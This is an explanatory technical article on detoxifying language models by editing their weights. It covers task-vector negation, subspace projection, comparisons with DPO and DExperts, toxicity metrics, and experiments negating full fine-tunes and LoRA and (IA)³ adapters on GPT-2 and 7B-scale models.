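# Subtracting toxic directions from language model weights without retraining

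## What does it mean to subtract toxicity from a model's weights?

Weight editing changes a language model's behavior by doing arithmetic on its weights, the numbers inside it, without further training of the finished model. One use is detoxification, which makes a model less likely to write toxic (rude, hateful or abusive) text. Two kinds of edit dominate the research. In negation, researchers train a copy of the model on toxic text, measure how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the original. In projection, they compare the model's internal states on toxic and harmless sentences, find a few directions that separate the two, and remove those directions from some of the model's weight matrices. Both are alternatives to preference tuning, the more common approach, which trains the model itself on pairs of better and worse texts.

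### Where the toxicity comes from

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds to compute these probabilities. GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many detoxification experiments, has about 355 million of them. A model's weights start out random. Training compares the model's predictions with the token that comes next at each point in a huge body of text, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more likely. Each adjustment is a gradient step, and the whole procedure is gradient descent.

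That procedure does not favour polite text over abusive text, and the training text, which comes mostly from the web, contains both. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) ran an automatic classifier over GPT-2's training documents and found 4.3% of them toxic, even though OpenAI had already blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities. Later collections are not much cleaner. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) put the toxic share of three widely used ones at 2.1% to 4.1% of pages, though under a wider definition that includes misinformation and the promotion of self-harm. A few per cent seems to be enough for a model to produce toxic text. When Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 harmless sentence openings and sampled 25 continuations of each, 48% of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation.

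Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific body of text. It starts from the finished weights instead of random ones and changes them only a little, but that can be enough to change the output drastically. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on toxic documents, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples rose from 33% to 93%. When they used non-toxic documents instead, it fell to 9%. The difference between the toxic model's weights and the original's shows what toxic training does to the model, and negation subtracts that difference from the original weights.

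### The parts of a transformer that matter here

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding (its starting list of numbers) and the output of every layer so far. Each layer computes its output from the residual stream and adds it back, so that output stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the closer the match, the more probable the token.

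Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on one token's state at a time. The feed-forward block consists of two matrices. The first holds a set of patterns, or keys. The block checks how strongly the current state x matches each key kᵢ and passes the result through a simple non-linear function f, which gives a coefficient mᵢ. The second is the value matrix. It holds one vector vᵢ for every key, and the block's output is the weighted sum of these vectors:

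FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

This reading of the block goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) then studied what the stored vectors do. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 value vectors each, and each vector raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. Graduate students inspected the 30 tokens that each vector in a sample promoted most. One vector favoured drinks, coffee, tea and soda. The students could tie 37% of the top tokens to some concept, against 16% for random vectors, so the idea that each vector stores one concept is only partly right. Still, if some vectors push the model towards slurs, the value matrix is an obvious place to intervene. Newer models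 such as Llama and Mistral use a gated variant of the block, but its output is still a weighted sum of value vectors, as Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

A running state is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a vector. A direction is a vector whose length is fixed at 1, so only where it points matters. We find how far a state extends along a direction by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results, which is called taking the dot product. For example, suppose states had two numbers instead of 768, and let u be the direction (0.6, 0.8). The state (2, 1) extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units along u. If toxic and harmless texts differed mainly along u, that 2 would be a rough measure of toxicity.

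A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few directions. Among vectors of three numbers, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the plane where the last number is zero, which contains (5, −2, 0) but not (5, −2, 1). The toxic subspace is the span of a few directions along which toxic and non-toxic texts differ inside the model. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) uses only two directions for GPT-2 medium, whose running state has 1,024 numbers, and ten for models with six or seven billion weights.

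Projection here means removing the part of a vector that lies in a subspace and keeping the rest. For example, the part of (2, 1) along u = (0.6, 0.8) is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no part along u. Multiplying any vector by the matrix I − P does the same thing, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and P is the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), obtained by multiplying u as a column by u as a row. For a subspace with several perpendicular directions, P is the sum of one such matrix per direction.

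Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for finding toxic directions. It takes a matrix and returns a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the matrix's rows each accounts for, which is measured by its singular value. For example, suppose a matrix has the rows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first two rows point along u = (0.6, 0.8), with lengths 5 and 10, while the third is perpendicular to u and has length 1. SVD returns u first, with a singular value of about 11.2 (the square root of 25 + 100), then (0.8, −0.6), with a singular value of 1. Keeping only u preserves nearly all of the matrix. In detoxification, each row is the model's state on a toxic sentence minus its state on a non-toxic partner, so the leading directions are candidates for toxic ones, though they may also reflect differences in topic or common words.

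### The two edits, and what "without retraining" means

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) introduced the task vector, which is calculated by subtracting each of a model's original weights from its fine-tuned value. Negation subtracts a scaled copy of this vector from the original weights.

**new weights = old weights − λ × task vector**

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.56 in the toxic copy. The task vector's entry for that weight is the difference, 0.06. With a scaling coefficient λ of 0.5, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.47. The same calculation applies to every weight. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by testing candidate values on held-out data.

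The projection method of Uppaal and colleagues, which they call ProFS, works on one matrix at a time.

**new matrix = (I − P) × old matrix**

Here the old matrix is the value matrix of a feed-forward block, with the value vectors as its columns, and P projects onto the toxic subspace found at that layer. The edit removes the toxic part of every value vector, so their weighted sum adds nothing along the toxic directions, whatever the input. Attention and the unedited layers can still add to those directions, and in GPT-2 medium ProFS edits only from layer 11 of 24 upwards.

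| | Negation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Toxic text | Pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences |
| Gradient steps | On a toxic copy only | None |
| Where it acts | Every weight that fine-tuning moved | Value matrices of the upper layers |
| Control over strength | λ, which can take any size | Number of directions to delete |

"Without retraining" means that the edited model itself gets no gradient updates. Negation still requires fine-tuning a separate, toxic model, which takes the usual amount of compute, but researchers then produce the edited model with a single subtraction. Projection requires no training at all. Researchers run the sentence pairs through the model in forward passes, which leave its weights unchanged, then use linear algebra to find the toxic directions and remove them from the weights. They still have to choose λ, the number of directions and the first layer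 to edit by trying values and looking at the results.

Either way, the resulting model has the same size and speed as the original, which is an advantage over methods that steer the model as it generates text. One such method, PPLM, took 14 seconds per text in tests by Gehman and colleagues, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

### Preference tuning with DPO

The usual yardstick for these edits is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It learns from preference pairs: two matched texts, one preferred and one rejected. For toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues pair a non-toxic passage from Wikipedia with a toxic counterpart that PPLM generated, and they feed the same kind of pairs to ProFS. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model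 as a reference and trains the model by gradient descent to reduce this loss, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

Here x is the opening, y⁺ the preferred continuation and y⁻ the rejected one; π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref the probability under the frozen copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the reference and the rejected text loses it. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

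### How researchers measure toxicity and damage

Most of these experiments score text with Detoxify, an open family of classifiers that Laura Hanu and the company Unitary released in 2020. It gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. The classifiers were trained on online comments, each rated by up to ten people, where "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion. The main weakness, which Hanu warns about in *Detoxify*, is that a comment containing swear words will probably be scored as toxic whatever its tone or intent, even if the writer is mocking themselves. A subtler concern applies to negation, because the edit and its test may draw on the same source. Ilharco and colleagues trained their toxic copy on Civil Comments, a collection of rated online comments, and one version of Detoxify was trained on Civil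 Comments too. The overlap exists if that version does the scoring.

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence openings for language models to continue, and a classifier then scores the continuations for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. For some prompts, every unmodified model they tried produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. These prompts tend to be toxic themselves, or to break off at an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". They form the "challenge" subset, which has 1,199 prompts in the version that Yang and colleagues use. This subset tests worst-case behavior, so a large drop in toxicity on it need not mean a large drop in everyday use. The original scores came from Perspective API, a classifier that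 its owner, Jigsaw, is about to shut down. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. After that, nobody can add new prompts scored on the same scale.

Toxicity scores can be safely compared only within a paper. Uppaal and colleagues report a toxicity of 48% for the unedited GPT-2 medium, while Yang and colleagues report 0.545 for the same model, although both use the challenge subset and Detoxify. Ilharco and colleagues report the share of a thousand generated texts that Detoxify classifies as toxic, which is 4.8% for GPT-2 Large before editing. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

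A low toxicity score is worthless if the model can no longer produce language. As a control, Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to get worse at predicting toxic text by running gradient descent in reverse. The share of toxic output fell to zero, but the model's perplexity rose from 16.4 to above ten billion, which made it useless.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, usually Wikipedia articles. A value of 30, roughly that of GPT-2 medium in the tests by Uppaal and colleagues, means the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. A rise in perplexity after an edit is a sign of damage, but an edit can also damage a model without changing its perplexity much. Yang and colleagues also measured how many tokens a model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the real ones. After one of their interventions on Mistral-7B,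 this overlap score fell from 0.221 to 0.179, while the logarithm of perplexity rose only from 1.76 to 1.77.

For larger models, researchers also measure benchmark accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues average it over seven standard tests of reading, common sense and school science, given without worked examples. In all seven, the model picks from a fixed set of answers, so its score could stay the same while its free writing got worse.

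## Why does subtracting a toxic fine-tune make a model less toxic?

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on GPT-2 in December 2022 and it worked well, but the reason isn't obvious. Fine-tuning on toxic text changes the weights in a way that makes toxic text more likely. Subtracting that change could just as well have made all the model's text worse, or had little effect on toxicity.

### The experiment on GPT-2 Large

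"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" trained GPT-2 Large on the comments in Civil Comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, making five passes through the data at a low learning rate, and computed the task vector. It then subtracted λ times that vector from the original model's weights, trying values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and kept the largest λ that left perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, within 0.5 points of the original model's. Finally, it sampled 1,000 texts from each model, starting each text with "I don't care if this is controversial" to draw out more toxicity, and scored them with Detoxify.

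| Model | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Toxic copy | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |

Negation cut the number of toxic texts from 48 in a thousand to 8. Perplexity rose by 0.5 points, the maximum allowed by the rule for choosing λ, so the small size of the rise partly reflects that rule. The experiment measured how much toxicity negation removes for a fixed increase in perplexity.

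The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of toxic texts fell from 4.3% to 1.8%. In GPT-2 Small, it fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, while a random vector brought it to 3.2%. The difference between 25 toxic texts and 32 could easily be chance. Ilharco and colleagues also found that toxicity, as scored by Perspective API, fell on RealToxicityPrompts, though they noted that a good deal remained on the challenge subset.

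### What the controls rule out

A random vector with the same length as the task vector in every layer changed neither toxicity nor perplexity in GPT-2 Large, so the benefit depends on the task vector's direction, not just on the size of the change to the weights.

Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments (those with toxicity scores below 0.2) tests whether it is necessary to train a toxic model first. This reduced toxicity, but it left 18 toxic texts in a thousand, compared with 8 for negation, and raised perplexity more. The difference of ten texts is of borderline statistical significance for a sample of this size, but negation did at least as well using only toxic text.

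Gradient ascent (gradient descent run in reverse) is the most direct way to make toxic comments unlikely, but it left the models producing gibberish. One reason is that the loss has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing it indefinitely. Detoxify's average scores, 0.45 for GPT-2 Large and 0.00 for GPT-2 Medium, mean little on such text.

This last comparison is somewhat unfair to gradient ascent, because negation had a tuned λ while gradient ascent ran at full strength. On image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues also tried moving only part of the way from the original weights towards the gradient-ascent weights, which gave a better trade-off than negation. They report no such test for text, so the control rules out only full-strength gradient ascent. A scaled-down version might match or beat negation on text too.

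### The second-order argument

Let θ₀ be the original weights, written as one long list, and τ the toxic task vector. Pick a kind of text and let L be the model's average loss on it, which is high when the model gives that text a low probability. A Taylor expansion approximates the edited model's loss from the shape of L around θ₀:

L(θ₀ − λτ) ≈ L(θ₀) − λ g·τ + ½ λ² τᵀHτ

Here g is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. τᵀHτ measures how sharply the loss curves along τ. Each kind of text has its own L, g and H, but the edit τ is the same for all.

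The linear term explains why subtracting τ raises the loss on toxic text. Fine-tuning starts by moving the weights against the gradient, so g·τ is negative and −λ g·τ is positive. Strictly, this holds only for the first steps of fine-tuning, while τ is the sum of all the steps. But Ilharco and colleagues found that in image models the direction of the task vector settles early in training, which makes it more plausible that g·τ is negative for the whole of τ.

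For other text, we want the linear term to be close to zero. We can expect this partly because pretraining has already flattened the slope on ordinary text, and partly because fine-tuning on different tasks seems to move the weights in nearly orthogonal directions, so the dot product of two task vectors is close to zero. If the gradient for another task points roughly along that task's own vector, its dot product with τ is also close to zero, and the edit has little effect on that task.

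The evidence for orthogonality comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ilharco and colleagues compared the task vectors of eight image tasks and found most pairs close to orthogonal. The exceptions were related tasks, such as two that involve reading digits. Toxic comments and ordinary comments are also related, so their task vectors may not be close to orthogonal.

The quadratic term limits how large λ can be. Doubling λ doubles the linear term but quadruples the quadratic one, so a large edit can do serious harm even when a small one does almost none. In the table, adding the whole task vector raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity from 16.4 to 16.6, and subtracting part or all of it raised it to 16.9. Perplexity on ordinary text rose in both directions, as expected if the original weights are near a minimum of the loss on that text.

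### An example with two weights

Imagine a model with two weights, and let a and b be the changes to them, so that the original model is at a = 0, b = 0. Suppose its losses are:

toxic loss = 3 − 2a − 0.2b + a² + b²

ordinary loss = 2 + 0.1a² + 10b²

Fine-tuning on toxic text minimizes the toxic loss at a = 1 and b = 0.1, so the task vector is (1, 0.1). The gradient of the toxic loss at the original weights is (−2, −0.2), and its dot product with the task vector is −2.02. Subtracting λ times the task vector raises the toxic loss to 3 + 2.02λ + 1.01λ² and the ordinary loss to 2 + 0.2λ². Perplexity is e raised to the ordinary loss.

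| Edit | Toxic loss | Ordinary loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic copy | 1.99 | 2.00 + 0.20 = 2.20 | 9.0 |
| None (λ = 0) | 3.00 | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| λ = 0.5 | 4.26 | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| λ = 1 | 6.03 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| λ = 2 | 11.08 | 2.80 | 16.4 |

At λ = 0.5, the toxic loss rises by 1.26 and the ordinary loss by only 0.05. The ordinary loss rises so little because it depends mostly on the second weight, which toxic training barely changed. If the task vector had been (1, 0.5), the same λ would have raised the ordinary loss to 2.65 and perplexity to about 14.

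This model's losses are exactly quadratic, so the expansion holds at any distance, whereas in a real network it holds only near θ₀. Results on model merging are somewhat reassuring about how far that range extends. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in one low-loss region. It also gives a bound showing that averaging two such models adds loss that grows at most with the square of the distance between them. But averaging gives weights between two trained models, while negation moves past the original model, away from the toxic copy, to weights whose loss was never evaluated in training.

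The linear term, g·τ, can also be close to zero for toxic text itself. If a model already predicts toxic text about as well as it can, fine-tuning has little left to improve. Ilharco and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image models, where negation reduced performance less on tasks that had gained less from fine-tuning. They regard this as a limitation of the method, since the edit may have the least effect on the models that most need it.

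### Do the weights really behave this way?

An older explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's outputs change linearly with them. The linear approximation is

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

where f(x; θ) is the output for input x and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the weights. The functions of this form make up the model's tangent space. If the approximation were exact, subtracting a task vector would have exactly the opposite effect on the outputs from adding it.

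In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether a linear approximation of CLIP still holds after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on eight image tasks and applied the resulting task vectors to its linear approximation. The approximation was much less accurate on the tasks than the fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning had moved the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

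Yet negation worked better in the linear approximation. The smallest CLIP model started with an average accuracy of 48.4% on the eight tasks. Negation lowered this to 24.0% when the researchers required the model to keep 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark. Subtracting the same vectors in the linear approximation lowered it to 14.8%, and doing the fine-tuning in the tangent space as well lowered it to 10.9%. So linearity seems to help negation, though it isn't necessary.

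They propose a weaker condition, weight disentanglement. With task vectors τ₁ to τ_T and coefficients α₁ to α_T, a model has this property if its output splits into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

Each part g₁ to g_T is zero for inputs outside its own task, and g₀ is zero for inputs inside any of them. Changing one task's coefficient therefore changes the model's output only on that task's inputs. To measure how far a model departs from this property, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often its prediction on one task changed when they added a second task's vector. In CLIP, such changes were rare near the original weights and became more common once the coefficients exceeded 1. Larger models were more disentangled, which may be why negation worked better on larger GPT-2 models. The property seems to come from pretraining, since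 accuracy stayed near chance when the researchers fine-tuned randomly initialised models and added up the task vectors.

The definition is mathematically equivalent to task arithmetic working, so it mainly gives a precise name to what needs explaining. It also assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. That is reasonable for satellite photos and handwritten digits, but toxicity depends on how a text continues, and the same opening can lead to an insult or a harmless sentence.

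### When is negation provably effective?

In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved conditions under which editing with task vectors works in a much simpler case, a one-layer transformer that sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has a pattern vector, and the label depends on whether an input contains more tokens equal to the pattern or to its negative. The dot product of two tasks' patterns, α, measures how related the tasks are. It is zero for unrelated tasks, positive for aligned ones and negative for contradictory ones, where improving at one means getting worse at the other.

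The edited model is θ₀ + τ₁ − λτ₂, which should perform well on task 1 and badly on task 2. Li and colleagues write the last term with a plus sign and a negative λ. They also tested the three cases on coloured handwritten digits, using a larger image model that had to tell odd numbers from even ones. They controlled how colour correlated with parity.

| Relation between tasks | Values of λ with a guarantee | Best λ on digits | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
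|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (α = 0) | Zero or any positive value | 0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Contradictory (α < 0) | Positive, up to the order of 1/α² | 1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |
| Aligned (α > 0) | No positive value | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |

Even for unrelated tasks, the guarantee weakens as λ grows, because the bound on task 1's error includes a term proportional to λ. Contradictory tasks also require a minimum λ, which the paper gives in three inconsistent forms. For aligned tasks, the theorem covers adding a little of τ₂ but not subtracting it, and in the digit experiment no value of λ removed one task while preserving the other.

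In an experiment closer to detoxification, Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on two *Harry Potter* books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first *Harry Potter* book. At λ = 1, the model's text overlapped 37% less with that book, 35% less with the second *Harry Potter* book, and 15% less with *Pride and Prejudice*. By analogy, subtracting a task vector for toxic comments should do the most unintended damage to the model's ability to write similar text, such as heated but legitimate argument.

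The theorem applies less to detoxification than its title suggests, because its proof starts from random weights. The model has therefore never learned task 2 unless someone adds τ₂, and λ = 0 already counts as successful forgetting. GPT-2, however, can write toxic text before anyone fine-tunes it. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) contains another proof about negation, but there the task vector is subtracted from the fine-tuned model, which restores the original. Neither proof covers removing something the original model could already do.

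### Subtracting output scores instead of weights

A toxic copy is also useful without any weight arithmetic. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, ran one alongside the original model and subtracted its scores for each possible next token. They called the toxic copy an anti-expert. In the simplest version, if z is the list of the original model's scores and z⁻ the anti-expert's, the next token comes from

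(1 + α)z − αz⁻

where α now sets the strength of the correction. A token loses out if the anti-expert favours it more than the original model does. The full version adds an expert, trained on non-toxic comments, and uses z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where z⁺ are the expert's scores.

Negation and DExperts would be the same method if the model's scores changed linearly with its weights, as they do in the tangent space. Fine-tuning changed the scores from z to z⁻, so subtracting λτ from the weights would change them by −λ(z⁻ − z). The edited model's scores would then be (1 + λ)z − λz⁻, which is the anti-expert formula with α = λ. Differences between the two methods come from the non-linear part of the network.

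In practice, the expert and anti-expert have different strengths. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 non-toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. With α = 2, the anti-expert alone reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 19%, but raised the perplexity of the generated text from 25 to 52. Adding the expert lowered the share to 13% and perplexity to 32. An expert and anti-expert trained on only about 650 comments each still reduced toxicity substantially.

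DExperts needs only the original model's scores, not its weights, and the anti-expert can be a smaller model. Liu and colleagues used it on a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface. Unlike negation, DExperts first discards every token to which the original model gives a low probability, so the subtraction cannot make one of them likely. However, it has to run two or three models for every token.

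### Plain negation on larger models

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) compared both methods in *UniDetox*, using models with about seven billion weights. They trained the toxic copies on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and tuned the strength of each method separately for each model. The test prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups. These statements are often hostile without being openly abusive. The table covers prompts about disability, which the training data did not include. It gives the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, with the perplexity of the generated text in brackets.

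| Model | Unedited | Negation | Anti-expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 (17.3) | 0.56 (25.9) | 0.65 (28.2) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 (10.7) | 0.47 (32.7) | 0.25 (28.7) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.49 (8.6) | 0.47 (9.4) | 0.35 (9.9) |

Negation beat the anti-expert on OPT, but on Falcon it tripled perplexity with only a small gain, and on Llama 2 it had almost no effect. On prompts about the groups the training data did cover, Llama 2's figure stayed at 0.58.

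A stronger edit was not usable, because at λ = 0.14 perplexity reached 26 on OPT, 73 on Llama 2 and 276 on Falcon. These perplexities are hard to reconcile with the linear picture, in which λ = 0.14 would be a very mild version of DExperts. On these models, subtracting the toxic task vector seems to move the weights outside the region where the second-order argument holds, even at a λ barely above the smallest non-zero value that Ilharco and colleagues tried on GPT-2.

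Other results on Llama-2-7B are more favourable, at least for some kinds of toxicity. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that plain negation reduced the model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4 to 17.3, with some loss of general skill. On ToxiGen the score fell only from 79.1 to 73.1, even though the researchers had used ToxiGen to train a toxic copy. Negation may therefore work better on open abuse than on veiled hostility, although the OPT result shows that it can reduce veiled hostility too.

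These models all date from 2022 and 2023. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) uses plain negation as a baseline on the newer Llama-3-8B. However, it takes its vector from an "uncensored" version of the model instead of one trained on toxic text, so it tests the removal of a different behaviour.

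## Can a small adapter trained on toxic text do the same job?

Computing a task vector for GPT-2 Large requires fine-tuning all 774 million of its weights. It takes less compute to freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies its calculations. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) worked out how to negate two common kinds of adapter, LoRA and (IA)³. On GPT-2 Large, negating either one reduced toxicity more than negating a full fine-tune did, though probably not for the reason the researchers suggest.

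### Negating a LoRA adapter

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. For an input x, the output changes from Wx to

Wx + BAx

A has r rows and B has r columns, where r (the rank) is a small number such as 8. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first. Zhang and colleagues attached adapters to attention's query and value matrices, which are separate from the feed-forward value matrices that projection edits. In GPT-2 Large, each query or value matrix in attention has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or about 1.6 million entries, while A and B together have 20,480 at rank 8. Over all 36 layers, the adapters have about 1.5 million trained numbers, or 0.2% of the model's total.

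Negating a task vector means flipping the sign of every entry. Flipping every entry of a LoRA adapter has no effect, because the adapter multiplies its two matrices together and (−B)(−A) = BA. Zhang and colleagues therefore flip only B. For example, let A be the row (1, 2), B the column (0.5, −1) and x the input (2, 1). Then Ax is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so BAx is (2, −4), and flipping B changes it to (−2, 4).

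| Adapter | Ax | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 4 | (2, −4) |
| Both signs flipped | −4 | (2, −4) |
| Only B flipped | 4 | (−2, 4) |

They also tried flipping both signs on GPT-2 Large, and the model wrote toxic text 34.3% of the time, the same rate as with the toxic adapter. This mistake is easy to make with standard software. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the manual for a popular adapter library, describes a default rule that multiplies A and B by the same weight and a separate option that flips only B.

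The scaling coefficient λ needs similar care. Multiplying one of the matrices by λ scales the adapter's effect by λ, but multiplying both scales it by λ², so λ = 0.4 would leave 16% of the effect instead of 40%.

### Negating an (IA)³ adapter

(IA)³ multiplies some of the numbers inside the model instead of adding to its weight matrices. In each layer it learns three vectors. Two rescale the keys and values in attention, and the third rescales the coefficients mᵢ in the feed-forward block, whose output becomes

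l₁m₁v₁ + l₂m₂v₂ + … + lₙmₙvₙ

Every entry of l starts at 1, so the model is unchanged before training. In GPT-2 Large, the three vectors have 7,680 entries per layer, about 276,000 in total, so (IA)³ trains less than a fifth as many parameters as LoRA does here.

Suppose toxic training raises one entry from 1 to 1.3, so that a value vector promoting insults counts for 30% more. Negation should lower the entry to 0.7, so that the vector counts for 30% less. For an entry l, the adapter's change is l − 1, so negation gives 1 − (l − 1), or 2 − l. The natural way to include λ is 1 − λ(l − 1), which gives 0.82 in this example when λ = 0.6.

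Flipping the sign of l itself would turn 1.3 into −1.3 and reverse activations that have nothing to do with toxicity. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, perplexity rose from 16.4 to 844. Using a smaller λ raised perplexity further, to three billion at λ = 0.1, because it multiplied the activations by numbers close to zero.

### Results on GPT-2 Large

Zhang and colleagues trained a full copy of GPT-2 Large and one adapter of each kind on 32,464 toxic comments, then negated all three. They closely followed the experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, using the same cut-off for toxic comments, the same opening for generated texts and the same rule for choosing λ. They counted a generated text as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.8.

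| Model | λ | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | – | 5.8% | 0.10 | 16.44 |
| Toxic full fine-tune | – | 50.2% | 0.59 | 16.46 |
| Toxic LoRA | – | 34.3% | 0.43 | 17.00 |
| Toxic (IA)³ | – | 20.5% | 0.26 | 17.33 |
| Negated full fine-tune | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.04 | 16.94 |
| Negated LoRA | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 16.67 |
| Negated (IA)³ | 0.6 | 0.9% | 0.03 | 16.92 |

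With the negated LoRA adapter, one text in a thousand was toxic, and perplexity rose by 0.23 points, less than half of the 0.5 allowed. The search for λ stopped at 1, so a larger value might have removed more toxicity. Before negation, the LoRA adapter was less toxic than the full fine-tune, but negating it worked better, so how toxic a copy becomes is evidently a poor guide to how well its negation works.

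Chance could explain some of the differences between the two papers' results, but not all of them. Both papers measured the same original model in nearly the same way, but Ilharco and colleagues counted 48 toxic texts in a thousand and Zhang and colleagues counted 58. Random sampling easily produces a gap of ten at this sample size. For the negated full fine-tune, the counts were 8 and 20, a gap that sampling alone would produce about once in 28 tries. For the toxic copies, the shares were 57% and 50%, a gap too large for sampling to explain. The training runs, or the settings for generating and classifying text, must have differed.

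The difference between LoRA's 1 toxic text and the full fine-tune's 20 is too large to be sampling noise. LoRA also does better than the full fine-tune reported by Ilharco and colleagues, which produced 8, though that advantage is less certain. The case for (IA)³ is weaker because its 9 toxic texts are fewer than 20 but no better than 8, so whether it beats full fine-tuning depends on which paper's fine-tune you compare it with. Each paper also gives only one result per method, and a thousand samples from one trained adapter cannot show how much the outcome would vary if someone trained it again.

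### Do fewer changed parameters mean less damage?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapters do better because they modify far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, and so are less likely to disrupt unrelated abilities. Their results mostly count against this. If they were right, (IA)³ would do the least damage, followed by LoRA and then full fine-tuning. Among the toxic models the order is reversed, with perplexities of 17.33 for (IA)³, 17.00 for LoRA and 16.46 for full fine-tuning.

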